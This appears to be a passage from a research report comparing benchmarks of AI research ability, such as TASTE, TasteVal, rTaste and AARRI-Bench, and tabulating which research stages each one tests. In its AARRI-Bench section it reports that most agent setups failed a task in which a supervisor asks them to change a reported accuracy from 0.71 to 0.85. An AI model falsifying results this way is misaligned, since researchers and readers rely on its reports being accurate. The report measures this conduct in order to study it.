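The invented project on small language models illustrates these abilities. The researcher *generates an idea* when she thinks of sorting the text by difficulty. She *ranks ideas* if she compares sorting with two other methods and decides which to try first. She *predicts a result* if she guesses, before any training, that sorting will lower the loss by less than 0.05. And she *chooses a problem that matters* when she decides that reading order is a better use of her time than cleaner data. Only this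 last decision is problem selection. A high score for one ability is weak evidence of the others, since someone who correctly predicts that most experiments will fail may never think of one that succeeds.

### Ideas rated before and after someone tries them

The simplest tests grade a model's written research ideas. IdeaBench and AI Idea Bench 2025 give a model the earlier work behind a published paper and compare its ideas with the paper's own. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, used human reviewers instead. More than 100 researchers in natural language processing took part, writing their own ideas and reviewing human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones.

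In a follow-up study, researchers carried out ideas from both groups, and the AI ideas lost their advantage, as Kanke (2026) notes in *RTASTE*. This doesn't show that the AI ideas were worse than the human ones. Someone reading a proposal can see that it is unusual, but may not notice that the effect is too small to measure or that a standard method already solves the problem. Ratings of untested ideas are therefore weak evidence about which ideas will work. Similarly, the innovativeness ratings from MLRC-Bench's LLM judge had almost no correlation with performance.

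Rating ideas one at a time also doesn't measure how similar they are to each other, so a model that repeats one decent idea would score as well as a model that produces many different ideas of the same quality. Chen (2026) found in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* that strong models produce reasonable ideas, but over a narrower range than human researchers do.

### TASTE: which proposal would an expert prefer?

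*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can rank research ideas. A model sees two proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred. Fable 5, the best of 19 models, picked that proposal 60% of the time over 92 pairs. The estimate for human experts is 77%.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each question, such as what research would help when a system's defences do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals entered the benchmark only if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer.

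To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues compared these answers with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The 77% therefore applies to clear cases. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance, so there is almost no shared expert opinion for a model to match on ordinary pairs of proposals.

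The researchers also had only ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models, which apparently couldn't search the web, had the resources to form a considered opinion.

Fable 5's score may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, a model whose preferences were unrelated to the experts' would usually score between 40% and 60%. If all 19 models were like this, and their preferences were also unrelated to each other's, the chance that at least one reached 60% would be more than one in three. But Fable 5 scored only 48% when it reasoned briefly, and longer reasoning improved its score by a similar amount in a version where models score one proposal at a time. A model that was only guessing wouldn't be expected to improve with longer reasoning in both versions.

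The other 18 models scored within the range that guessing would produce. However, some of the models' mistakes have little to do with judging research. Their preferences shifted when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the researchers hid the question. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a low TASTE score can understate what a model knows about research.

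### Predicting which candidate to run

An agent can often write many candidate programs in the time it takes to run one, so it has to choose which ones to run. Foster and colleagues built their AI Research Preference Models to make this choice on AIRS-Bench. At each step, the agent writes 15 modified versions of an earlier solution. The preference model compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament, based on their plans, their code and the scores of earlier solutions, and the agent runs only the winner. Foster and colleagues ask for a ranking instead of predicted scores because they found that language models are unreliable at predicting scores.

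One version of the preference model only reasons about the candidates, while the other first runs small pilot experiments, which use up some of the agent's 24 hours. To measure how much a perfect choice would help, the researchers also ran every candidate at each step and kept the one with the best validation score, without counting the extra time against the agent's limit.

| How the agent chooses what to run | Average AIRS-Bench score | Share of the possible gain |
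|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.4% | 0% |
| Reasoning only | 71.1% | 42% |
| Reasoning after pilot experiments | 72.9% | 70% |
| Best validation score after running every candidate | 74.8% | 100% |

The last column is a calculation from the scores. For reasoning only, it is (71.1 − 68.4) / (74.8 − 68.4), or 42%.

The same model wrote the candidates and chose among them, so the gain can't have come from a more knowledgeable judge. Pilot experiments, which human researchers also use to choose between ideas, closed more of the gap than reasoning alone, even though they took time away from the search.

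Even an ideal choice adds only 6.4 points. The candidates all address the same task and build on the same earlier solution, so many probably perform about equally well. A laboratory choosing between two research programmes may have far more at stake, but it can't complete both to find out which is better.

### TasteVal: reaching an expert's score with less computing

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. They measure the last two. Their eight tasks, which they keep secret to prevent contamination, cover work such as selecting training data and fine-tuning language models. Each task has a fixed goal and a numerical score.

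The model under test acts as the "Researcher" and never writes experiment code. It describes an experiment in words, and a "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one GPU and reports the results. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of GPU time or five days have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each task is the expert baseline.

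The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the processor time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. Because two runs rarely end at the same score, the comparison uses the weaker run's final score. If the expert finishes at 70% accuracy after 40 hours and the model passes 70% after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes at 60% after 40 hours, and the expert reached 60% after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

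Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing for experiments as the best human attempts, at about a thirtieth of the average cost. The interval is wide because results vary greatly across the eight tasks. The older model o1 scored 0.07.

A multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean the model's final results were 2.3 times as good. Once a model passes the expert's final score, further improvement doesn't raise its multiplier. Final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, while the multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025.

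The experts were still better at telling a real effect from chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied when they repeated an identical experiment, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point.

#### What happens without a clear metric

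For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions that hide the scoring method and the validation data. The Researcher is told only that a hidden score exists, so it has to decide how to measure its own progress, which is part of problem framing. On these versions, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057.

Both models built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5 often looked for public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test, whereas Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of the training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. With only four tasks, neither fall in the multiplier is statistically significant. The human experts always had the metric, so it isn't known whether they would have lost as much without it.

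#### Old ideas in new combinations

Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 search the literature and classify 540 final submissions from 18 models. Some submissions tuned a known recipe, some combined known components, and some substantially changed a component. None of them, and none of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, included a component that was new to the literature.

The human submissions didn't include any inventions either. Of the human submissions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% changed a component. The tasks apparently reward skilful use of known methods within 40 hours of computing, so the absence of inventions from the models' submissions doesn't show that models are less inventive than people.

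#### Guessing the score in advance

Jaffe and Sherburn also used TasteVal's logs to test directly how well models predict results. They took 1,173 experiments from the runs and asked models to predict each validation score from the experiment's description and the earlier results in the same run. They divided each error by the typical score change between consecutive experiments in that run.

A forecast that repeats the last score has an average error of 0.608. Repeated training runs of the same experiments suggest that random variation would leave even a perfect forecaster with an error of at least 0.211. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. Forecasts like these could save computing time by letting a Researcher skip experiments whose results it already knows, but they don't show which experiments would be worth running.

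### rTaste: choosing what to test after reading a paper

In rTaste, unlike TasteVal, the agent chooses its own question. Kanke gave six models seven NLP papers from August and September 2026, recent enough that few follow-up studies existed. The agent receives a paper and its code, but no suggested gap or direction. It can search the literature, then proposes five small experiments to show whether a direction deserves a larger study.

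For each experiment, the agent writes down a hypothesis, the closest earlier work and a "registered event", such as one method beating another by at least five percentage points. It then estimates the probability of each event and ranks the five experiments from most to least worth pursuing. Each model does this once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies that draft, criticise and revise.

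Before each experiment runs, two language models search the literature to determine whether it is new. A separate agent then carries out every experiment, including those ranked last, with up to 45 minutes on one GPU. After a rerun on a fresh machine, the same two models and a third audit the results. They judge whether the experiment was valid and followed the plan, and rate its research value from 0 to 3.

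#### Sound experiments, mostly predictable ones

Of the 415 experiments, 194 were sound, valuable and new. Reviewers, which were also language models, judged that 73 of these went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would think of. About two thirds of all the experiments that ran built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction.

Models often proposed similar experiments. When Kanke asked each of them for ten follow-ups based on the paper alone, 44% of the proposed experiments matched a follow-up on those lists. One paper presents a faster way of generating text and includes an appendix with an argument that the method is correct. All four larger models, working alone or as teams, proposed the same check of that argument as their first experiment.

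This may be sensible, since an obvious check can be the most useful thing to do with a new paper, and the auditors tended to rank obvious experiments higher. But it gives little evidence that agents can find questions that other researchers would have missed.

#### Forecasts and first choices

Kanke grades the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The agents averaged 0.192. Always predicting the average rate from the other papers would have scored 0.240.

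The agents could therefore predict the results to some extent, but not because they had designed the experiments. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the written plans, predicted them about as well. The agents' literature searches and work with the code had no measurable effect on their forecasts.

An experiment can also succeed without its registered event occurring, because the agents set their own thresholds. On one paper, four agents proposed tests of the same hypothesis, and the reviewers thought all four results supported it. The events occurred for the three agents that had set the threshold at five percentage points, but not for the fourth, which had set it at eight. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol generally chose stricter tests than the Claude models, so their events occurred about half as often.

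The rankings were less impressive than the forecasts. An agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment the agent had written down first was the favourite about as often. Agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first and then rank their experiments in roughly the order they had written them. Their first choices were also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

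Language models made all these judgements, and two of them were also among the six being tested. The auditors knew the results when they rated research value, and they preferred experiments whose events had occurred, mostly because the evidence was clearer. An agent could therefore have had good reasons to rank an important but risky experiment first and still have lost credit because the result was unclear.

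### What could count as the right answer

Expert agreement, the standard in TASTE, can be applied to ideas that nobody has tried, but experts often disagree. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements in the discussions they recorded to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Experiments could resolve the factual disagreements, but not the differences in weighting. A model that matched expert opinion perfectly would also share the experts' mistakes, such as dismissing ideas that later turn out well.

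TasteVal, the preference models and rTaste's forecasts avoid this dependence on opinion by using later results. But a result depends on both the idea and how well it was carried out. In rTaste, the auditors judged 18% of the experiments run by Claude Opus 5.5 to be unsound, compared with 3% of those run by GPT-6.1 Sol. Even a flawless experiment shows only whether the idea worked, which doesn't establish that the question was important.

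A paper's later influence is a closer measure of whether its question mattered. *TastyBench*, from 2025, uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper collects citations. Models compared summaries of papers and were poor at predicting which would be cited faster. Its developers suspect, with good reason, that citations are a flawed measure. A paper may be cited often because its authors are famous, its topic is fashionable or it contains a convenient dataset. Influence also takes time to appear, and by then the paper and its reputation may be in a model's training data.

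### Which test covers which ability

The entries below are an interpretation of what each test measures.

| Test | Generating an idea | Ranking ideas | Predicting a result | Choosing a problem that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si, Yang and Hashimoto's study | Yes | No | No | Only as part of the idea |
| TASTE | No | Yes | No | Partly, between written proposals |
| AI Research Preference Models | No | Yes | Only which candidate will do better | No |
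| TasteVal | Yes, but not graded separately | Yes, but not graded separately | Yes, in a separate test | No |
| rTaste | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, starting from one paper |
| *TastyBench* | No | Yes, for published papers | No | Partly, through citations |

TASTE partly tests the choice of problem, because most of its pairs compare proposals written for different questions. A researcher who prefers one proposal may think that its problem is more important, or only that its method is better. The single overall score doesn't separate these reasons.

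The eight stages suit only the two tests in which an agent does part of a research project. These marks are also an interpretation.

| Stage | TasteVal | rTaste |
|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Supplied | Partly scored, starting from one paper |
| Problem framing | Supplied, but partly exercised when the metric is hidden | Partly scored |
| Method ideation | Exercised | Partly scored |
| Experiment design | Exercised | Scored, through validity |
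| Implementation | Supplied by the Coder | Supplied by a separate agent |
| Execution | Supplied by the Coder | Supplied by a separate agent |
| Analysis | Exercised | Absent |
| Reporting | Absent | Absent |

frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that even if AI systems took over every task with a metric to improve, people would still have to decide which metrics are worth improving.

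rTaste gets closest to that decision, but the agents knew that all five of their experiments would run, so a bad ranking cost them nothing. Kanke suggests giving an agent a fixed budget to divide among its own proposals, letting it change its mind after the first results, and giving human researchers the same budget for comparison.

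## What the benchmarks cover and miss, stage by stage

Thirteen of the sixteen benchmark suites compared here give the agent both the research question and the way to measure the answer. Nearly all sixteen require the agent to find a method, design experiments and interpret results, but few grade these steps separately.

### Sixteen suites in one table

The table below combines the marks from the earlier sections. The marks are this report's own interpretation of the benchmark papers. The table covers only tests in which an agent carries out at least part of a machine learning project, so it leaves out PaperBenchX and *Into the Unknown*, which mostly concern other sciences, and TASTE, in which a model only chooses between written proposals.

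Some earlier entries were mixed, such as "mostly supplied", but counting requires one mark per stage. These rules settle the doubtful cases:

- The standard version of a suite decides the mark. Variants that hide the metric or give the agent a human idea don't count.
- If the designers supply part of a stage but leave the agent real choices, the stage is exercised. If they leave only gaps in a finished plan, it is supplied.
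- A stage is "partly scored" if its grade covers only part of the stage or also reflects other stages. The main count treats it as scored.
- If the agent must complete a stage that nobody grades, the stage is exercised.

The third rule is deliberately generous so that doubtful cases count against the claim being tested, which is that benchmarks barely cover the choice and framing of problems.

| Suite | Selection | Framing | Ideation | Design | Implementation | Execution | Analysis | Reporting |
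|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench | Supplied | Supplied | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Absent |
| MLE-bench | Supplied | Supplied | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Absent |
| RE-Bench | Supplied | Supplied | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Absent |
| MLRC-Bench | Supplied | Supplied | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Absent |
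| FML-bench (2026) | Supplied | Supplied | Exercised | Exercised | Supplied | Supplied | Exercised | Absent |
| PaperBench | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Scored | Scored | Supplied | Absent |
| EXP-Bench | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Partly scored | Scored | Scored | Scored | Absent |
| FIRE-Bench | Supplied | Supplied | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Partly scored | Absent |
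| AIRS-Bench | Supplied | Supplied | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Absent |
| ResearchGym | Supplied | Supplied | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Absent |
| MLR-Bench | Partly scored | Partly scored | Partly scored | Scored | Partly scored | Partly scored | Partly scored | Scored |
| ResearchArena | Partly scored | Exercised | Partly scored | Scored | Exercised | Exercised | Partly scored | Scored |
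| Shadow evaluations | Supplied | Supplied | Partly scored | Partly scored | Exercised | Exercised | Partly scored | Scored |
| InnovationEval | Supplied | Supplied | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised |
| TasteVal | Supplied | Supplied | Exercised | Exercised | Supplied | Supplied | Exercised | Absent |
| rTaste | Partly scored | Partly scored | Partly scored | Scored | Supplied | Supplied | Absent | Absent |

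### Counting by stage

The next table counts the marks in each column. Its last column counts all the suites in which the agent has to do the stage, whether or not the stage is graded.

| Stage | Supplied | Absent | Exercised | Partly scored | Scored | Exercised or scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | 13 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Problem framing | 13 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Method ideation | 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
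| Experiment design | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Implementation | 3 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| Execution | 3 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| Analysis | 1 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| Reporting | 0 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

In both of the first two rows, the only suites outside the "supplied" column are MLR-Bench, ResearchArena and rTaste. No suite has a separate grade for either problem selection or framing.

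No suite fully grades method ideation either, but only PaperBench and EXP-Bench give the agent a method. In ten suites, the agent has to find its own and gets credit only if the final score improves. More suites leave experiment design at least partly to the agent than any other stage, and PaperBench is the only one that doesn't.

Implementation and execution have identical marks in every row. In these suites, the agent that writes the code also runs it, so the table gives no reason to treat them as separate abilities. PaperBench and EXP-Bench do grade them separately, which matters because agents in PaperBench's early results wrote plausible code that rarely ran to the end.

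Every suite needs a research question, but twelve leave out reporting by never requiring a paper. An agent's results on these twelve therefore give no evidence about whether it can write up its work honestly.

The tasks are well specified, as the usual complaint about benchmarks says, since thirteen suites fix the question in advance. But these counts don't support the other half of the complaint, that benchmarks concentrate on execution. The suites test writing and running code no more often than finding methods, designing experiments or interpreting results, and most combine all of these in one final score.

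### How far the result depends on the coding rule

Apparent coverage depends heavily on the counting rule. If only grades count, including partial ones, every stage looks thinly covered, with two to five suites each. Problem selection and implementation tie at three, so a reader might conclude from grades alone that benchmarks test the choice of a question as often as they test coding.

The looser rule, which credits a benchmark for each stage it exercises, is the better measure of coverage because a bad program still lowers the agent's score in the ten suites that exercise implementation. The thirteen suites that supply the question, by contrast, can't show whether the agent would have chosen a good one. Under the looser rule, three suites cover selection and three cover framing, while thirteen to fifteen cover each stage from ideation to analysis.

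Under a stricter rule that ignores partial grades, the counts for selection and framing are both zero. These two stages rank near the bottom under all three rules, but the ranking of the other stages depends on the rule. Design and analysis each have two more suites with grades than implementation does, and changing a couple of marks would remove that lead.

Counting similar suites separately could also distort the totals. MLAgentBench, MLE-bench, RE-Bench, MLRC-Bench, AIRS-Bench and ResearchGym all have the same marks, and FML-bench and TasteVal share a different set. Counting each set of marks once leaves ten. In three, the agent must choose a question, and in eight it must write code, so the gap is smaller but still clear.

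The six identical rows also show a limitation of this coding, which records whether a suite requires a stage but not how much of it. Combining standard techniques for a Kaggle contest and inventing a method that beats a published one both count as exercising ideation, although the second is much harder.

Another reader might assign some marks differently. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) had a second person re-code ten of the AI systems surveyed in *Autonomous Research Agents*. The two coders agreed about which materials the developers had released for nine of the ten systems, but they agreed about how autonomous the system was for only five. The second coder read only abstracts, which probably lowered agreement. Judging whether a benchmark gives the agent its question is more like judging which materials were released, because a reader can usually check the task instructions. Under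 the looser rule, ten marks for problem selection would have to change before its total matched implementation's.

### Where published maps agree and disagree

The *MLRC-Bench* paper makes a similar comparison of eight works across four stages: problem identification (recognising gaps in existing methods), method proposal, experiment design and code implementation. Six of the eight use measured performance as the score: MLAgentBench, MLE-bench, RE-Bench, MLRC-Bench itself, MLGym (a set of machine learning tasks) and DiscoPOP (in which a language model writes new functions for training other models). The paper marks all six as covering code implementation, and none as covering problem identification or experiment design.

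The two works that do get those ticks, The AI Scientist and a study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, rely on judges. The AI Scientist is a system that writes whole papers, and in the study, researchers rated human and AI ideas. Neither is a benchmark in the usual sense, so the comparison contains no standard test of problem identification.

The comparison in the *MLRC-Bench* paper matches the sixteen-suite table on problem selection, which the table marks as supplied for all four suites that appear in both. They differ on experiment design because the paper defines it more narrowly, as choosing datasets, baselines and metrics.

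Tie and colleagues use a third definition and reach the opposite conclusion about MLAgentBench. They treat it as mainly a test of "experimental preparation", a stage that includes defining variables, selecting datasets and generating analysis code. An agent that only edits a training script is doing part of this stage, although its work would not count as experiment design in the *MLRC-Bench* comparison.

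#### Does RE-Bench test method proposal?

The *MLRC-Bench* paper gives RE-Bench a full tick for method proposal. It gives MLAgentBench, MLE-bench and MLGym only a "~", meaning some but not all of their tasks require proposing a method. Ding and colleagues place RE-Bench among benchmarks of research execution, and describe it as a comparison of agents and humans on engineering tasks with a fixed time budget. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists RE-Bench as "cross-phase", outside any single stage.

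These classifications record different things. An agent that has to make a training script run faster must find a method for doing so, but the scorer measures only the running time. "Exercised" records both facts. A tick for method proposal doesn't show that only the running time is scored, and the label "execution" doesn't show that the agent has to find a method.

The half-mark "~" is useful because it shows when only some of a suite's tasks need a new method, which the marks used here don't. But it doesn't show how new the method must be, and RE-Bench doesn't check for originality.

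#### Benchmarks filed by stage

Kong and colleagues list 52 entries, with PaperBench appearing twice. Coding and experiments have 20 entries, far more than any other stage. Idea generation has seven, literature review and figures have six each, and paper writing has three. The rest cover peer review, replies to reviewers, talks and slides, and work that spans more than one stage.

This is weaker evidence that benchmarks concentrate on coding than it looks, because the category is very broad. It covers writing code, running experiments and analysing the results, and it includes EXP-Bench, which grades experiment design. Filing each benchmark under one heading also hides part of what some of them test. MLR-Bench is under coding and experiments, though its agents begin with a workshop topic and end with a paper. Ding and colleagues group MLR-Bench with benchmarks that share "a strong mechanical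 signal", such as a score on held-out data, but language models grade its ideas, experiments and papers.

Kong and colleagues' eight stages don't include a separate one for choosing a problem, so their list can't show whether tests for it are scarce. Every scheme leaves something out. The *MLRC-Bench* comparison has no column for analysis or reporting, and the eight stages used here don't include reading the literature, for which Kong and colleagues found six benchmarks.

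They also point out failures that arise between stages. An agent may run a sound experiment and then claim that it proves more than it does, or have a promising idea that fails once the agent writes the code. Tests of single stages miss such failures, and counting the stages a suite covers doesn't show whether it would catch them. Kong and colleagues conclude that no benchmark yet evaluates the complete process with the rigour expected of human research.

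#### Would idea benchmarks change the count?

Including the seven idea-generation benchmarks, such as IdeaBench and AI Idea Bench 2025, could weaken the claim that problem selection is nearly absent. The sixteen-suite table omits them because they mainly grade ideas or hypotheses instead of research projects. If each counted as a partial test of problem selection, the total would rise from 3 of 16 to 10 of 23.

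According to Kong and colleagues, benchmarks at this stage assess the novelty, feasibility, diversity and potential of ideas. The grade usually covers the problem and the method together, and a novel, feasible idea may still answer a question that hardly matters. One of the seven, HindSight, comes closer to measuring whether the problem matters because it judges ideas by their later impact. It found that the ideas a language model rated as more novel tended to have less impact (a correlation of −0.29), so novelty grades are a doubtful substitute for a grade on the choice of problem.

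Some benchmarks test ideas, but few require an agent to choose a question and then deal with the results of that choice when the experiments run.

#### Checks on AI research systems

Ding and colleagues similarly find that the checks on AI-generated research are strongest for coding and execution, where a program can run the code or compare a number with a held-out result. The checks are weakest at the two ends of the research process, "deciding what is worth studying and whether a result is real".

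This is only indirect evidence about benchmarks, because the coded part of their survey covers 24 working AI research systems, five of them from outside machine learning. It describes which stages the systems automate and what their developers disclosed. A system may choose its own hypotheses even if no benchmark requires it to, and a benchmark may test a stage that few systems attempt.

People often supply the topic outside benchmarks too. Of the 24 systems coded, ten generate ideas and 17 run experiments, but a person provides the topic for 20. Only nine come with any reported method for checking whether their output is new. Benchmarks that supply a topic therefore resemble the way developers currently use these systems, but they don't show what would happen if nobody provided one.

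Fourteen suites exercise or score analysis, but far fewer test the second weak point, whether a result is real, which is the part of analysis that Ding and colleagues worry about. Much of the analysis in these suites consists of choosing the attempt with the best validation score. An agent can do this well without knowing why the attempt worked or whether the gain would survive a repeat.

### Testing how a researcher behaves

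Some qualities of a good researcher don't belong to any one stage, such as noticing suspicious data, admitting that a project has failed, or refusing to change a result. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduces AARRI-Bench to measure these qualities. Its 82 tasks come from researchers' own experience and concentrate on things that people find easy and agents often get wrong. A script checks the files the agent leaves behind, and the agent must pass every check to succeed.

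In one task, the agent reviews a paper with fabricated data. Every reported result ends in the same digit, which a human reader would probably notice. Of the 16 combinations of model and scaffold in the main experiment, only Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code found the pattern. The others mostly criticised smaller flaws.

In another task, a supervisor asks the agent to change an accuracy of 0.71 to 0.85 because the hypothesis predicts the higher figure. Only 40% of 20 combinations, including some with older models, passed. Some of the others may have refused to change the figure and then failed on a lesser requirement, since the average agent passed 72% of the task's separate checks.

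Claude Opus 4.7 in a simple scaffold had the best overall result, 68.3%. Several successors to that model have since been released, so the score is a poor guide to current agents. The tasks are more informative here, because they test conduct that medals and accuracy figures don't measure.

However, they do so under easier conditions than those of a real project. In one task, the agent gets logs from five failed rounds of tuning and is asked whether the team should continue or try something else, so it already knows that stopping is an option. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such prompt, and the hard part for them was thinking to go back and start again. In a task about selective reporting, the agent's supervisor wants to publish the one significant result out of twelve. The instructions mention the need to correct for multiple tests and give the corrected threshold, 0.05/12 ≈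 0.0042, so the agent has to act on the problem but doesn't have to discover it.

Wang and colleagues assign 40% of the tasks to their two highest levels, which they say require finding promising directions or defining problems independently. This is hard to confirm because the scoring scripts rely heavily on matching expected text, which the researchers acknowledge makes the evaluation less robust, and almost all tasks take under ten minutes. In one task, the agent must propose new research directions without rewording rejected ones. An agent could pass by remembering the rejected ones, even if its new proposals were poor.

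For these reasons, AARRI-Bench adds evidence about judgement during a project but little about how projects begin. Its tasks also vary too much to be summarised in a single row of stage marks, since one may test reviewing and another debugging.

The researchers compare it with eleven other suites and credit none of them with testing a researcher's personal qualities. The rest of their comparison is less convincing. They list MLE-bench, but not EXP-Bench or MLR-Bench, as having fine-grained evaluation, although MLE-bench grades only a file of predictions and the other two grade several steps. They don't credit AIRS-Bench with end-to-end tasks, yet they associate it with full research lifecycles in the text. Labels such as "fine-grained" and "end-to-end" are evidently too loose to show which stages a suite tests.

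### Problem selection is still nearly absent

Among suites in which agents carry out research, problem selection is nearly absent under every rule. The three exceptions are limited. In MLR-Bench the agent chooses within a workshop topic, in ResearchArena within a field, and in rTaste among follow-ups to one paper. Language models do the grading in all three. People helped check MLR-Bench's judges and looked for invented results in ResearchArena, but no suite has a panel of experts separately grade an agent's choice of problem.

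A task can be called "open-ended" even when the agent is given the problem. RE-Bench's tasks are open-ended because a score can always improve. Kirgis and colleagues use the word for research questions without a fixed answer, and they take those questions from unpublished papers. In both cases, the agent has a great deal of freedom in how it works on the problem it is given.

Benchmarks from 2026 have changed this only slightly. One of the seven suites in the table from 2023 to 2025 made the agent choose a question, as did two of the nine from 2026. TASTE, also from 2026, partly tests judgement of a problem's importance, but the model doesn't have to come up with the problem. No suite lets an agent decide which of several unrelated problems to spend a budget on.

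### Problem framing has more exceptions

In the main count, three of the sixteen suites exercise framing, the same number as for problem selection, but the framing count depends more on whether partial coverage is included. TasteVal's hidden-metric tasks exercise part of framing. The shadow evaluations left a little of the framing to the agents, and one agent replaced its original question after its first ideas failed. Including both would raise the framing count to five and leave problem selection at three.

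Most of the progress in 2026 concerns one half of framing, the measure of success. TasteVal's hidden-metric tasks and FrontierML both leave the agent to measure its own progress, but the designers still set the goal. An agent could become good at building test sets that predict a hidden score without having to turn a vague concern into a question.

That other half remains largely untested. FIRE-Bench's broader questions are a step towards testing it, but the benchmark supplies the data and the metric. MLR-Bench, ResearchArena and rTaste require the agent to form its own question, but their grades are a poor measure of how well it does so. A low feasibility grade, for example, may mean that the question was too vague to answer, or only that the proposed experiment needed too many processors.

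## Why execution is tested most, and what high scores show about automating research

Thirteen of the sixteen suites test how well an agent answers a question it is given. In debates about automating AI research, "execution" often means all of this work, from finding a method to interpreting the results. That is much broader than the single stage of running experiments, so "carrying out" a project is a clearer name.

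### Why designers supply the question

A program can grade an agent's work only if someone has decided beforehand what counts as a good result, and that decision is a large part of problem framing. MLE-bench, for example, excludes every competition whose description left an important ambiguity. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 earlier benchmarks for research, software and other computer work. Ten rely on software tests, a task metric or a check against a known answer, and only four rely mainly on a rubric. The other nine combine methods or use different ones for different tasks.

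Developers can also train models more easily on work that a program can check. When Epoch AI examined whether AI progress had sped up, the three measures that showed acceleration mostly covered programming and mathematics. Automatic checking makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up elsewhere. If it hasn't, benchmark scores will rise fastest for the abilities that are easiest to train and won't show that other abilities are lagging.

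Expert grading could cover the rest, but it is slow and expensive. PaperBench's experts needed tens of hours per submission, and the shadow evaluation team spent over a hundred hours on the logs of a few projects. Grading the choice of research question would take even more people, because experts disagree so often. In TASTE, before any discussion or filtering, two researchers preferred the same proposal in only 53% of pairs. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability *q*. Two experts then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². If that equals 0.53, *q* is about 0.62, and a majority vote would need roughly 25 experts to be right nine times out of ten.

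Human results for comparison are also easiest to find when the research question is given. Kaggle has leaderboards and published papers have results, but hardly anyone records the questions that researchers considered and rejected. Collecting new human results is expensive. If two people each attempted 50 tasks of 32 hours, their 3,200 hours of work would cost $320,000 at the $100 an hour implied by PaperBench's estimate. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that people could do most of the tasks behind its original measurements in eight hours or less. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

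The last obstacle, which more money wouldn't remove, is that it may take years to learn whether a research question was worth asking. ResearchArena and rTaste avoid the wait by using LLM judges, but most benchmark designers have preferred grades that people trust.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

Company records show that researchers, like benchmark designers, mostly give agents work on questions that people have already chosen. OpenAI sorted the tokens (word fragments) that its coding agents produced from January to August 2026 into Epoch AI's six phases. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still "a minimal fraction" of the total.

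This share would probably be small even if agents made many of the decisions. A decision to abandon a line of research can fit in one sentence, while the code for one experiment may be thousands of lines long. The better evidence is OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

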